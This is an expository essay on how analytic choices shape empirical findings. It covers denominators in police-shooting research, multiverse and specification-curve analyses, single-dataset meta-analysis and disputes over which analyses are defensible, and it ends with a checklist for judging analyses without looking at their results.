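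Better data can help with the factual part. One test compares traffic stops made before dark with those made after, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson et al., 2020) found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark, which suggests bias in whom officers stop. Records of people officers notice but don't stop would be even more useful, and cameras could provide some of them. But data can't settle whether "bias in the use of force" should include an ordinary use of force in a stop that only happened because of someone's race, because that depends on how we define the concept. Someone judging an officer's conduct during stops may leave it out, while someone judging the police force as a whole has good reason to include it.

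### A retracted answer to a different question

In 2019, David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and colleagues reported in the journal PNAS that white officers were no more likely than other officers to fatally shoot minority civilians. But their data contained only people whom police had fatally shot. They could therefore estimate how likely a person shot by a white officer was to be Black, but not how likely a white officer was to shoot a Black person.

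Suppose white officers meet 9,000 white civilians and shoot 9, and meet 1,000 Black civilians and shoot 3. Black officers meet 5,000 of each and shoot 5 of each. Only 25% of the people shot by white officers are Black, compared with 50% for Black officers, because white officers meet fewer Black civilians. Yet white officers shoot 3 in every 1,000 Black civilians they meet, while Black officers shoot 1 in every 1,000.

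Knox and Mummolo pointed out the mismatch. Johnson and colleagues first issued a correction and then, in July 2020, retracted the paper because people kept citing it as evidence about the probability of being shot. They stood by the data and the statistical analysis. The calculation was sound, but it answered a question that few readers were asking. An AI system has to check what the study divided by, because checking the arithmetic or whether the code runs would not catch this problem.

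### Naming the choice that matters

Someone who asks a chatbot whether American inequality has risen doesn't need a list of eight accounting differences. "Economists disagree" is worse, because it suggests that they might disagree about whether the before-tax share rose at all. The answer should name the one or two choices responsible for most of the difference, and say whether each is about facts or about definitions. For example:

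The top 1%'s share of US pre-tax income rose between 1979 and 2019 by about 4 percentage points on one leading estimate and 8 on another. The biggest reason for the difference is that researchers disagree about who receives business income missing from tax returns. Better ownership records could settle that disagreement. After tax, the estimated increases are about 1 and 7 points, and they also depend on whether you count public services as income that everyone shares equally.

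Which analytic choices an AI should mention depends on the question. Tax evasion matters if the user asks how large the top income share is, but much less if they ask how fast it has grown. When nobody has published a breakdown like the one for top incomes, an analyst with the data can change one choice at a time to see which ones affect the result most.

An answer about police shootings should start with the denominator. If a user asks whether American police are more likely to shoot Black people, the chatbot can say that, relative to population, they are more than twice as likely to do so. It should add that Fryer found no difference among comparable arrests in Houston, and that this doesn't rule out discrimination because bias may affect who gets arrested. If the user has quoted only one of these figures, the chatbot helps most by identifying its denominator.

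## Running all the reasonable analyses: specification curves and multiverses

Changing one choice at a time can miss a choice that matters only in combination with another. A *multiverse analysis* avoids this by running every combination of the reasonable options for each choice and reporting all the results. A *specification curve* plots those results in order of size, with the choices behind each one shown beneath it, and usually comes with a statistical test on the whole set. Both methods give a reader hundreds of answers instead of one, which makes them easy to misread.

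### Listing the options and running them

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated the method on two studies by the psychologist Kristina Durante and her colleagues, one of 275 women and the other of 502. Durante's team had reported that during the fertile part of their cycle, single women were less religious and more inclined to vote for Barack Obama, while women in committed relationships were more religious and more inclined to vote for Mitt Romney.

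Steegen and colleagues first listed the choices in preparing the data. Where they could, they took the options from Durante's other papers, so that the original researchers would probably accept them. For the larger study, they found five ways to define the fertile days, three ways to predict a woman's next period, three ways to decide who was single, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women who were unsure of their dates, which makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations. Sixty of these were inconsistent, because they used one measure of a woman's cycle length to decide whether to include her and another to predict her next period. Dropping them left 210 versions of the data set, compared with 120 for the smaller study.

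In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) set three conditions for including a specification: it must fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another one. For example, taking the logarithm of *x* + 1 gives almost the same results as taking the logarithm of *x* + 1.1, so an analyst who included both would count one analysis twice. If there are still too many combinations to run, they suggest running a random sample of a few thousand.

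Durante's team found a statistically significant result for religion in both studies. When Steegen and colleagues ran the same test on every version of the data, the result was significant in only 7 of the 120 versions of the smaller study and 88 of the 210 versions of the larger one. For social attitudes, voting and donations, the result was significant in about half of the 210 versions.

They then arranged the results in a grid, with the options along the edges, to find which choices mattered. One that mattered a lot was how to classify the women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The result for social attitudes was almost always significant if the analyst counted these women as single, and never if she counted them as in a relationship. A clearer survey question would remove that choice and cut the 210 versions to 70, which Steegen and colleagues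 call "deflating" the multiverse.

### Do hurricanes with female names kill more people?

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, tried their specification curve method on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths because people take them less seriously. The journal that published the claim had also printed four critiques, each arguing for a different analysis.

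They identified five choices: which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, what to control for, which type of regression to use, and whether to expect a bigger effect in more destructive storms. The options gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from about 1 fewer death to 12 more for a storm with a feminine name, and 1,704 of them had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant. The plot showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices. They pointed out that critics could have reported any of nearly 1,700 specifications without a significant effect, and defenders any of the 37 with one.

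These counts alone don't show whether 37 significant results are more than chance would produce. All 1,728 estimates come from the same 94 or fewer storms, so an accident that affects one estimate tends to affect the others, and no simple formula gives the number to expect by chance. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the storms and left everything else alone, so that any remaining link between names and deaths was a coincidence. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 data sets. The joint p-value is 425/500, or 0.85, so the 37 significant results look like chance.

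This test assumes that any storm could have received any name. That isn't quite true here, since Atlantic hurricanes only had names of one sex before 1979.

The table shows this finding beside two from an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, some of which had distinctively Black names. Each cell gives the result and then its joint p-value.

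| Finding | Median estimate | Share with the predicted sign | Share with that sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricanes cause more deaths | 1.63 deaths (0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (0.85) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points (under 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (under 0.002) |
| Black names benefit less from a better résumé | 2.0 points (0.03) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.16) |

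The evidence for fewer callbacks is strong, but the evidence about better résumés is weak, even though all 90 estimates had the same sign. The 90 specifications were so similar that they would often agree by chance. They also agreed on a sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets, and because the test counts ties as half, the p-value was 0.125.

### What the joint p-value means

Shuffling works for experiments. Without random assignment, shuffling would also break the links between the treatment and the control variables, so the simulated data would no longer resemble the real data. The analyst instead removes the estimated effect. Suppose a specification finds that well-being is 0.1 points lower for each daily hour of screen time. The analyst adds 0.1 points to each teenager's score for every hour, which brings that estimate to zero. She then draws new samples from the adjusted data,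 with some teenagers appearing more than once and others not at all, and reruns the analysis on each sample. The guide to specr, a software package for these analyses, calls this forcing the null on the data.

The joint test can be reliable even when the individual regressions are not. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) reports a simulation using a type of regression that didn't suit the data. Each regression alone found a non-existent effect more than 40% of the time, but the joint test did so only about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

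A low joint p-value means a set of results like this one would be unlikely if there were no relationship in any of the specifications. It doesn't give the size of the relationship or identify the best specification, and a bias that affects many of the specifications could also produce a low p-value. A high p-value doesn't prove there is no effect, because the data may be too limited to detect one.

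In *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, Semken and Rossell (2022) showed that the joint test on the median can give a false positive. They simulated a treatment with no effect and a control variable related to both the treatment and the outcome. The estimate is about 1 without the control and 0, the correct answer, with it. The median of the two is 0.5, and the test gave a false positive in all 100 simulations. Simonsohn and colleagues could fairly reply that the specification without the control is invalid and should have been excluded. But the result then depends heavily on which specifications analysts admit, and they often include specifications with and without controls because they don't know which is right.

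Semken and Rossell prefer to weight each specification by how well the data support it. This solves the problem in their simulation but would not solve it in general, because a variable can predict the outcome very well and still be the wrong thing to control for. An example is the number of goals a player has scored, when the outcome is whether the player is sent off.

### Twelve estimates for one county

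The two analysts in the minimum wage example disagreed about whether to compare the county with its neighbours or with the nation. Suppose they agree to run a multiverse and find two more choices. Some employers missed a month of the survey, and the analysts can drop them, carry their last figure forward or fill the gap from similar employers. They can also either subtract any difference in growth between the county and its comparison group before the wage rise, or ignore it. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 specifications. The table gives the estimated effect on employment in percentage points.

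| Missing reports | Earlier growth | Compared with neighbours | Compared with the nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the employer | Ignored | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| Drop the employer | Subtracted | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Carry forward | Ignored | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Carry forward | Subtracted | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Fill from similar employers | Ignored | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| Fill from similar employers | Subtracted | +0.3 | −0.5 |

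The estimated effect is a gain in every comparison with the neighbours and a loss in every comparison with the nation. The other two choices change the size of the estimate but never its sign. So the analysts can stop arguing about missing reports and investigate the comparison group, for instance by checking whether employers moved jobs across the county line.

The median of the 12 estimates is −0.1, halfway between the two middle estimates, −0.5 and +0.3. A chatbot that reported this median would tell the resident that the wage rise had almost no effect, which neither analyst believes. The median is +0.9 for the comparisons with neighbours and −1.75 for those with the nation. It would be better to report both groups and explain that they differ in the comparison used.

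### Counting analyses as if they were votes

Suppose the analyst who prefers the national comparison thinks of four more versions of it, such as one that leaves out the county's own state. The new versions give −2.8, −2.2, −1.8 and −1.2. The results change from 6 losses and 6 gains to 10 losses and 6 gains, and the median moves from −0.1 to −1.1. But nobody has collected new data or found a new reason to prefer the national comparison.

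An analyst could do this on purpose. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) warns that researchers can still add or omit specifications selectively, and recommends asking a wider group of experts to propose them. It could also happen unintentionally, because people tend to think of more variations on the method they know best.

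*A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase "illusion of probability" for the mistake of treating a common result as a likely one. A histogram of estimates looks like a probability distribution, so a reader who sees that 10 of 16 are negative may conclude that there is a 62.5% chance of job losses. That conclusion would be right only if each specification were equally likely to be correct. A multiverse isn't a random sample of the reasonable analyses, and its specifications aren't independent of each other.

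They recommend a *possibilistic* reading instead, in which every result from a justified analysis is a possible answer, and how often a result appears doesn't make it more or less likely. The effect in the county could then be anything from −3.0 to +2.0, and adding the four versions doesn't change that range. To narrow it, someone has to show that a particular analysis is wrong.

The possibilistic reading has weaknesses too. A single bad specification can distort the range. For example, including the comparison of July with December, which gives −9, more than doubles it. Adding specifications can widen the range but never narrow it, so being more thorough tends to make an analyst seem less certain. Rohrer and colleagues point out that few readers find this reading attractive even when they accept every specification, partly because journals value findings that confirm something.

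Ignoring frequency altogether would also be a mistake. If a comparison with neighbours, a comparison with similar distant counties and an experiment all showed job losses, their agreement would be real evidence, because each has different weaknesses. Sixteen variations on two comparisons don't provide that kind of evidence. A chatbot summarising a multiverse should therefore count the approaches that could fail for different reasons and give little weight to the number of variations on each.

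Frequencies have a legitimate use. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values in a multiverse and interpret the average as the p-value of a hypothetical researcher who preregistered a randomly chosen combination of analytic choices. The average shows how easily a researcher could have obtained a significant result, but not whether the result is true.

### Teenagers and screens

Both sides of the dispute over screens and teenagers' well-being have used specification curves. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found only a small negative link between screen use and well-being in three large surveys, and pointed out that the link with regularly eating potatoes was nearly as negative. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that they had found a substantial link between social media use and lower well-being among girls in the same surveys.

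Orben and Przybylski ran 20,776 specifications on the British survey alone. The estimates ranged from −0.266 to +0.165. The median was −0.032, meaning that each additional standard deviation of technology use was associated with well-being about 3% of a standard deviation lower. Most of the negative results came from specifications without control variables. With controls, 39% of the estimates were negative, 24% were positive and 37% were indistinguishable from zero.

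The opposite messages come mainly from what each team grouped together. "Technology use" in the 2019 analysis included television, games and computers as well as social media, and the overall result combined girls with boys. Twenge and colleagues looked at social media and at girls separately. Semken and Rossell's reanalysis shows how much such grouping can hide:

- In a survey of about 75,000 American students, those who watched more television were less likely to have thought about suicide, while those who used electronic devices more were more likely to have done so. Averaging the two gives an association close to zero.
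- In the British survey of about 12,000 teenagers, those who used social media more rated their own well-being lower, but their parents rated it higher. These also nearly cancel out.
- The association between social media and well-being differed considerably between girls and boys.

So the median specification, like the −0.1 in the county, may summarize the whole set accurately and still be wrong about each part. The number of survey questions that measure each thing can also distort it. As Semken and Rossell point out, if nine of ten questions measure nearly the same thing, an average over all ten mostly reflects that thing.

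The two conclusions are compatible. On the broad question, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, combined the 1,667 British specifications that used total technology use and included controls. They estimated an association of −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.01. This supports Orben and Przybylski but doesn't test the claim about girls and social media, which still stands as a description of these surveys. Whether social media causes the harm is a separate question that none of these curves can answer, since unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. A parent who asks a chatbot whether screens are bad for teenagers could get this reply:

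Surveys show little or no link between total screen time and teenagers' well-being, but the same surveys show that girls who use social media more tend to have worse mental health. They can't show how much of this link is caused by social media and how much comes from unhappy girls using it more.

### Why an ordinary meta-analysis is too confident

Bartoš and colleagues needed a new method to combine the 1,667 estimates, because an ordinary meta-analysis assumes that each estimate comes from different data. If *K* separate studies each have a standard error of *s*, their average has a standard error of *s*/√*K*. For example, the average of twelve separate surveys of the county, each with a standard error of 0.5 points, would have a standard error of 0.14 points.

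However, the 12 estimates in the county multiverse all come from one survey. If 100 analysts ran exactly the same analysis on it, the formula would give a standard error of 0.05, as if they had interviewed 100 times as many employers, even though they would know no more than the first analyst did.

The correction is to give each estimate only 1/*K* of its usual weight as evidence, so that the information in the data counts once. In practice, the analyst multiplies each squared standard error by *K* before combining the estimates. If the analyses differ only by chance, the standard error of the average is then *s*, however many there are. If they also differ because of the analysts' choices, with a standard deviation of *τ*, the two formulas are:

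ordinary meta-analysis: √((*s*² + *τ*²) / *K*)

single-dataset meta-analysis: √(*s*² + *τ*² / *K*)

The corrected formula divides *τ*² by *K* but not *s*², because running more analyses can reduce the uncertainty about how much choices matter but not the sampling error. For the 12 estimates, *s* is 0.5 and *τ* is about 1.56, so the standard error is 0.47 with the ordinary formula and 0.67 with the corrected one. With thousands of analyses, the ordinary figure would approach zero and the corrected one would approach 0.5.

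The difference can reverse a conclusion. For screens, an ordinary meta-analysis would have given an interval from −0.011 to −0.009 and seemingly overwhelming evidence of a negative association. Bartoš and colleagues also combined the 14 follow-up estimates of marital status and heart disease. Their average ratio was 1.12, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.28. With the ordinary method, the data appeared to be about 120,000 times more probable if marital status made a difference than if it didn't, but after the correction they were about 7 times more probable if it made no difference. The figure of 7 depends partly on assuming that any effect could be very large, which counts against a small effect.

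But a correct standard error doesn't make the average meaningful. In the county, the average is about −0.4, with a corrected interval from roughly −1.7 to +1. That average mixes two incompatible comparisons, and the interval excludes both analysts' original answers. Bartoš and colleagues say that researchers should combine estimates only if they share an estimand, and that two separate clusters can suggest they don't. They also assume that the analyses represent the full range of plausible ones, which they admit is harder to defend for a multiverse than for a many-analysts study.

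They seem to break the rule about estimands themselves when they discuss the red card study. They combined all 29 teams' results into an odds ratio of 1.24 and called it strong evidence of bias against darker-skinned players, even though the teams had answered different questions and the data can't show why those players got more red cards.

### What a multiverse is good for

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman have all worked on these methods, and Gelman co-wrote the paper by Steegen and colleagues. The three conclude that a multiverse is a valuable tool as long as nobody takes it too seriously.

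In their view, multiverse analysis works best as a way to criticise a study. To establish that the published result was fragile, Steegen and colleagues only had to show that the same researchers could reasonably have analysed the data differently and found no effect. They didn't have to find the right way to measure fertility. For this purpose, it may not matter if some specifications answer slightly different questions, as long as the researchers might plausibly have tried them.

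A multiverse can also persuade people that a result is solid, but only if nearly all the specifications agree. Rohrer used one in 2017 to show that birth order has little to do with personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference, and the plot showed which ones a researcher could have picked to claim otherwise. Orben and Przybylski's curve didn't persuade Twenge and her colleagues, who rejected some of the choices that went into it.

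Rohrer and colleagues are most sceptical of using a multiverse to find the answer to an open question. Running every combination of control variables lets researchers avoid stating their causal assumptions, but nobody can tell which controls are appropriate without them. The number of analyses can also make the result look more authoritative than it is. Hardly anyone can examine thousands of regressions, each with its own faults, as closely as a critic can examine one.

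They compare the multiverse to the textbook formula for the standard error of a poll. With 1,000 respondents split evenly, the formula gives about 1.6 percentage points. The real error is usually larger, because some people don't answer and others misunderstand the question, but pollsters still use the figure as a baseline. An AI system can likewise treat the spread of a multiverse as a baseline, with the real uncertainty usually larger.

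## Deciding which analyses count as defensible

The spread of results in a multiverse depends on which analyses its author includes. In the county example, an analyst who left out the national comparison would have found only job gains. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method, attributes the disagreement in many-analysts studies to defensible choices rather than error. That seems too generous, since some researchers in the DACA task selected non-veterans by mistake. Someone has to decide which analyses are defensible, and whoever does can influence the answer.

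### Choices that matter and choices that don't

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts analytic choices into three types. The options in a choice are *equivalent* if there is good reason to expect the same answer from each, apart from chance. They are *non-equivalent* if there is good reason to think one is better or they measure different things. They are *uncertain* if the choice may well matter but nobody can say which option is right.

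Their example is an invented study of whether inflammation causes depression, with simulated data on 300 people. Because they wrote the simulation, they know that one more standard deviation of inflammation directly raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. The imaginary researchers can't observe inflammation itself, so they rely on four biological markers.

A few marker readings are implausibly high, as happens when a laboratory test goes wrong. Three common rules for excluding such readings leave between 283 and 289 people, so the rules are equivalent. Using one marker and using the sum of several are non-equivalent, because each marker is noisy and adding them up cancels some of the noise. If four markers each have a correlation of 0.60 with true inflammation, their sum has a correlation of 0.83.

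Whether to control for fatigue is uncertain. If inflammation makes people tired and tiredness makes them depressed, controlling for fatigue correctly isolates inflammation's direct effect on depression. But if inflammation and depression both make people tired, controlling for fatigue makes inflammation look protective and hides its real effect. This happens because, among equally tired people, those with little inflammation must be tired for some other reason, which will often be depression. The simulation works this second way, but the researchers couldn't discover that from their data, because both accounts predict the same pattern of correlations.

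| Analyses | Number | Median estimate | Range | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,216 | 0.01 | −0.16 to 0.25 | 27% |
| Justified choices, fatigue left out | 6 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.16 | All |
| Justified choices, fatigue controlled for | 6 | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.01 | None |

The full multiverse crosses 19 ways to measure inflammation with 16 sets of controls and 4 treatments of extreme readings. Anyone who relied on its median would conclude that inflammation has no effect. The two small sets show that everything depends on fatigue, so the researchers know what to investigate next. (The correct set gives 0.15 and not 0.20 because the markers are imperfect.)

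Uncertain choices are the hard ones because they look like equivalent ones, in that the analyst prefers neither option. An analyst who confuses the two may run both options and average the results, but averaging 0.15 and −0.02 gives a number that is wrong under either account of fatigue. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend keeping the options in separate sets and looking for new evidence, such as an experiment, that could decide between them.

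Even one or two bad options per choice can also make most of the possible analyses unjustified. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and only one option is justified each time, then only 1 of the 32 possible combinations (3%) is justified. With three options each, it is 1 in 243.

This happened to some extent in the dispute over teenagers and screens. One questionnaire that Orben and Przybylski used has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, which means that 80% of the variation in scores is signal. A single item from it has a reliability of about 0.14, but they still included more than 15,000 shortened versions. This noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of −0.10 would appear as −0.09 with the full questionnaire and −0.04 with one item. Their median of −0.032 is therefore probably too close to zero. Even if every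 specification had used a single item, though, the corrected median would still be small, at around −0.08.

Sorting analyses by whether they are defensible could give analysts back the freedom that multiverse analysis was meant to take away. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that analysts must justify each decision with evidence or theory. Their own paper shows why this matters, because several of its examples of bad choices come from a multiverse that Stern and colleagues published to dispute Gangestad's findings about which male bodies women prefer. Stern and colleagues used five measures of men's upper-body strength, and Gangestad objects that only two of them independently predicted how dominant the men looked to raters. The objection favors his side, but anyone can check it without using the women's preferences that were in dispute.

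### Billions of regressions on the welfare state

The largest argument so far over which analyses count as defensible concerns political science. In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) examined four topics: what makes welfare states generous, what makes countries democratic, what makes regional governments in China provide public services, and what makes people trust institutions.

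For the generosity of the welfare state, they took 18 possible causes, such as trade union membership and unemployment, in 33 countries. The causes can form 262,143 sets. They combined each set with 7 samples of countries, 3 periods, 6 measures of generosity, 4 ways of adjusting for lasting differences between countries or years, and 3 types of standard error. This makes 396,360,216 regressions and about 3.6 billion estimates.

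Most of the 18 causes were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of their estimates, even with a lenient 10% threshold. Almost all had many significant estimates in both directions. To find out which choices mattered, Ganslmeier and Vlandas repeatedly picked a regression at random and changed one thing about it. Changing the countries or years altered the conclusion far more often than changing the control variables did.

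Katrin Auspurg, who had reanalysed the red card data with Josef Brüderl, replied in a letter to the same journal. According to her research group's summary, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025), she argued that a few carefully chosen models are a better test than billions of mechanically generated ones, and that including unjustified models vastly overstates the uncertainty. She reanalysed the link between union membership and social spending with a restricted set of models.

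In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) argued that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set of models risks excluding the disagreement the exercise is meant to measure. They added that even in Auspurg's own set, over 65% of the union estimates were not statistically significant.

### Testing both arguments on trade unions

The union case is a good test because Ganslmeier and Vlandas, in *Taking stock of Welfare State Determinants*, list every option they used. One choice was among four versions of *fixed effects*, adjustments that give a separate baseline to each country, each year or both. An invented example with two countries shows what these adjustments do. In country A, union membership falls from 70% to 50% of workers while social spending rises from 25% to 30% of GDP. In country B, membership falls from 20% to 10% while spending rises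 from 15% to 20%.

| Fixed effects | What the regression compares | Points of spending per extra point of membership |
|---|---|---|
| None | All countries and years | +0.16 |
| Year | Countries in the same year | +0.22 |
| Country | Each country with itself over time | −0.30 |
| Both | How much each country changed relative to the other | 0 |

The regressions give estimates with different signs, but they don't contradict each other. The country with stronger unions spends more, both countries spent more as their unions shrank, and the country whose unions shrank more increased its spending by at least as much as the other. Someone who wants to know whether unions cause higher spending can't treat the regressions as interchangeable.

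Other options also changed the question. Three of the six outcomes measure how generous a welfare state is, and the other three measure how much its generosity changed from the year before. Five of the seven country samples each cover only one group of countries, such as Scandinavia, where unions may really play a different role. So it isn't surprising that samples and outcomes mattered more than controls.

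Some options are worse than others. A third of the regressions used simple standard errors, which treat Sweden in 2004 and Sweden in 2005 as independent evidence. These standard errors are usually too small for data of this kind, so they produce too many significant results in both directions. Many of the regressions also controlled for left-wing parties' share of cabinet posts. If unions help those parties win and the parties then raise spending, this control removes part of the effect of unions from the estimate.

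Auspurg is right that most of the regressions have little to do with any one question. Suppose a researcher asks whether spending in rich countries rises when their unions grow. She might keep only the three outcomes in levels, the two broad country samples, the full period, models with both kinds of fixed effects, and standard errors that account for repeated observations of the same country. That leaves 6 of the 1,512 combinations, before she chooses any controls.

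Ganslmeier and Vlandas anticipated part of this criticism. They dropped regressions in which the cause under study correlated above 0.5 with a control, and separately kept only the best-fitting 10% of models. The results hardly changed. But neither filter would catch the mistake of including fatigue in the simulated study. Fatigue's correlation with any single marker is at most 0.30, so it passes the first filter. Its correlation with depression is 0.65, higher than any other variable's, so the second filter would favour the models that include it.

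Their objection to narrowing is stronger for the measure of generosity. In a recession, more people claim benefits and GDP falls, so spending as a share of GDP rises even if nobody's benefits improve. An index of what people are entitled to doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out much of what governments spend. Experts can defend both, so a set of analyses that used only one would hide a real disagreement. Ganslmeier and Vlandas make the same point about democracy, which researchers measure with at least three rival indices.

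Crossing options mechanically also doesn't always make results look unstable. In the data on trust, people who were satisfied with the government trusted institutions more in nearly every specification. The two attitudes are so closely related that this isn't a very demanding test, but it shows that the method can give a stable answer.

The 65% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an estimate can be insignificant without having the opposite sign. Suppose every regression in a set gives an estimate close to +0.10 with a standard error of 0.07. None is significant, but they all agree, so the problem would be too little data rather than conflicting methods. The headline finding was that signs flip, and the reply includes no mention of significant negative estimates in Auspurg's set.

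Both sides would lose little if, instead of pooling all the models or deleting most of them, researchers sorted them into small sets, one for each question and one for each uncertain assumption. Results also look more stable when people choose robustness checks for each paper individually. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports such checks on 110 articles from leading journals, in which 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

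### Whether politics decides what counts

If reasonable people can disagree about which analyses are defensible, their politics may influence which ones they accept. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for this influence in the immigration and welfare experiment. The experiment's organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration.

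The average estimates were close, at 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means that immigration increases support for social programmes. After adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found a difference of 0.085 (standard error 0.031), which is the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates.

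They traced about two thirds of the difference to combinations of five choices, such as whether to measure the stock or the flow of immigrants and which countries to include. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. They think the original study missed the effect of ideology because it controlled for the teams' choices, which are how ideology would affect the estimates. Controlling for occupation when measuring pay discrimination creates the same problem.

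The adjusted difference is much larger than the raw one mainly because it controls for discipline. Such a control can legitimately increase a difference. Suppose that in each of two disciplines, pro-immigration teams get estimates 0.06 higher than anti-immigration teams, but one discipline's methods lower everyone's estimates by 0.06. If 80% of the pro-immigration teams and 20% of the anti-immigration teams belong to that discipline, the raw difference is only 0.024.

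Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion. The original regression gave each mix of disciplines its own baseline, so it compared teams only with others of the same mix. Four teams had a mix that no other team shared, so their 80 estimates, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis, couldn't affect the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams could be compared with others, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the study that had produced the teams' estimates.

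The comment reports results from 84 models in all, according to a passage reprinted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. In 81 of them, the effect of ideology was indistinguishable from zero. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, where they deny that there was a coding error and see no need for a correction. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also wrote that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and suggested that this may be a sign of bias. If half of all studies were robust, the chance that ten picked at random would all be fragile is about 1 in 1,000. But critics tend to write about papers that already look doubtful, so the record could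 reflect how they choose studies rather than how they test them, and in either case it has no bearing on whether the four teams should count.

Each side has a specification curve. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a significant effect, at the 10% level, in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl found one in under 4% of theirs. Borjas and Breznau combined options from their own paper, while Auspurg and Brüderl included other ways of coding disciplines. So the share of significant models depends mostly on who chose the models.

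The critics have the better argument. "Error" may be too strong a word, because a category with one member always drops out of a regression, but a main result should not depend on a classification that excludes four teams from the estimate for no theoretical reason. Their reanalysis doesn't show that ideology has no effect, however, because an experiment with nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a real one. The difference that Miao, Pritchard and Zou reported between the two camps comes from the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm an effect.

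A reader of the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare, so a finding that it increases support isn't obviously the "pro-immigration" result.

An AI system should therefore describe ideological bias in this experiment as possible but unproven. It also shouldn't reject an analysis because of its author's politics. Those politics may be a reason to examine the analytic choices closely, but they can't show that any choice is wrong.

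### Why ratings and credentials help only a little

The evidence is mixed on whether having experts grade the analyses would avoid these arguments. Highly rated papers agreed more closely in the finance study, but neither ratings nor expertise helped predict the results in the red card study or the random sample of 100 studies.

In Borjas and Breznau's data, other participants graded each team's design from a written description, without seeing its results or knowing whose it was. On a standardised scale, the designs of moderate teams averaged 0.35, those of anti-immigration teams 0.03 and those of pro-immigration teams −0.33. The lower-graded designs may have been worse, but the reviewers may also have preferred familiar ones, and Borjas and Breznau accept that an unconventional model could be closer to the truth. Reviewers also couldn't detect coding mistakes from a written description.

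Ratings are less trustworthy when the reviewers know the result. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts that differed only in whether student activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the version that favoured the activists higher. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion supported left-liberal views.

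Credentials are a limited guide because they describe the researcher, not the analysis. A professor can misread a survey code, and specialists in a field tend to share its analytic habits. Experts are most useful when they give a reason that others can check. A comment such as "Four teams have no effect on this estimate" is more useful than a grade of 3 out of 7, whoever makes it.

### A checklist that ignores the result

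The questions below put these lessons in order. Answering them requires a description of the method, and sometimes the code and data, but not the estimate.

1. **Does the analysis answer the stated question?** Check the population, the outcome, the comparison and what is held fixed. If it answers a different question, put it in a separate set and don't count it as disagreement.
2. **Could a control variable be a result of the thing under study?** If so, reject the analysis, unless the question is only about a direct effect. If experts can defend both directions of cause and effect, treat the choice as uncertain.
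3. **Do the same data contain a clearly better measure?** Judge measures by their reliability and by how well they predict things other than the outcome in dispute.
4. **Do the assumptions fit the data?** Reject standard errors that count each year in the same country as independent evidence, for example.
5. **Which cases affect the estimate?** Count the people, countries or teams that still contribute after all exclusions and controls, and check that they match the description. This would have caught both the non-veterans and the four missing teams.
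6. **Is it a minor variation on an analysis already in the set?** If so, group the two together, so that they don't count as separate evidence.
7. **Would the same objection apply to an analysis with the opposite result?** Write down each reason for rejection before looking at the estimates, and apply it to every analysis.

When critics disagree about whether an analytic choice is a mistake, as they do about the four teams, the choice counts as uncertain until someone settles the disagreement.

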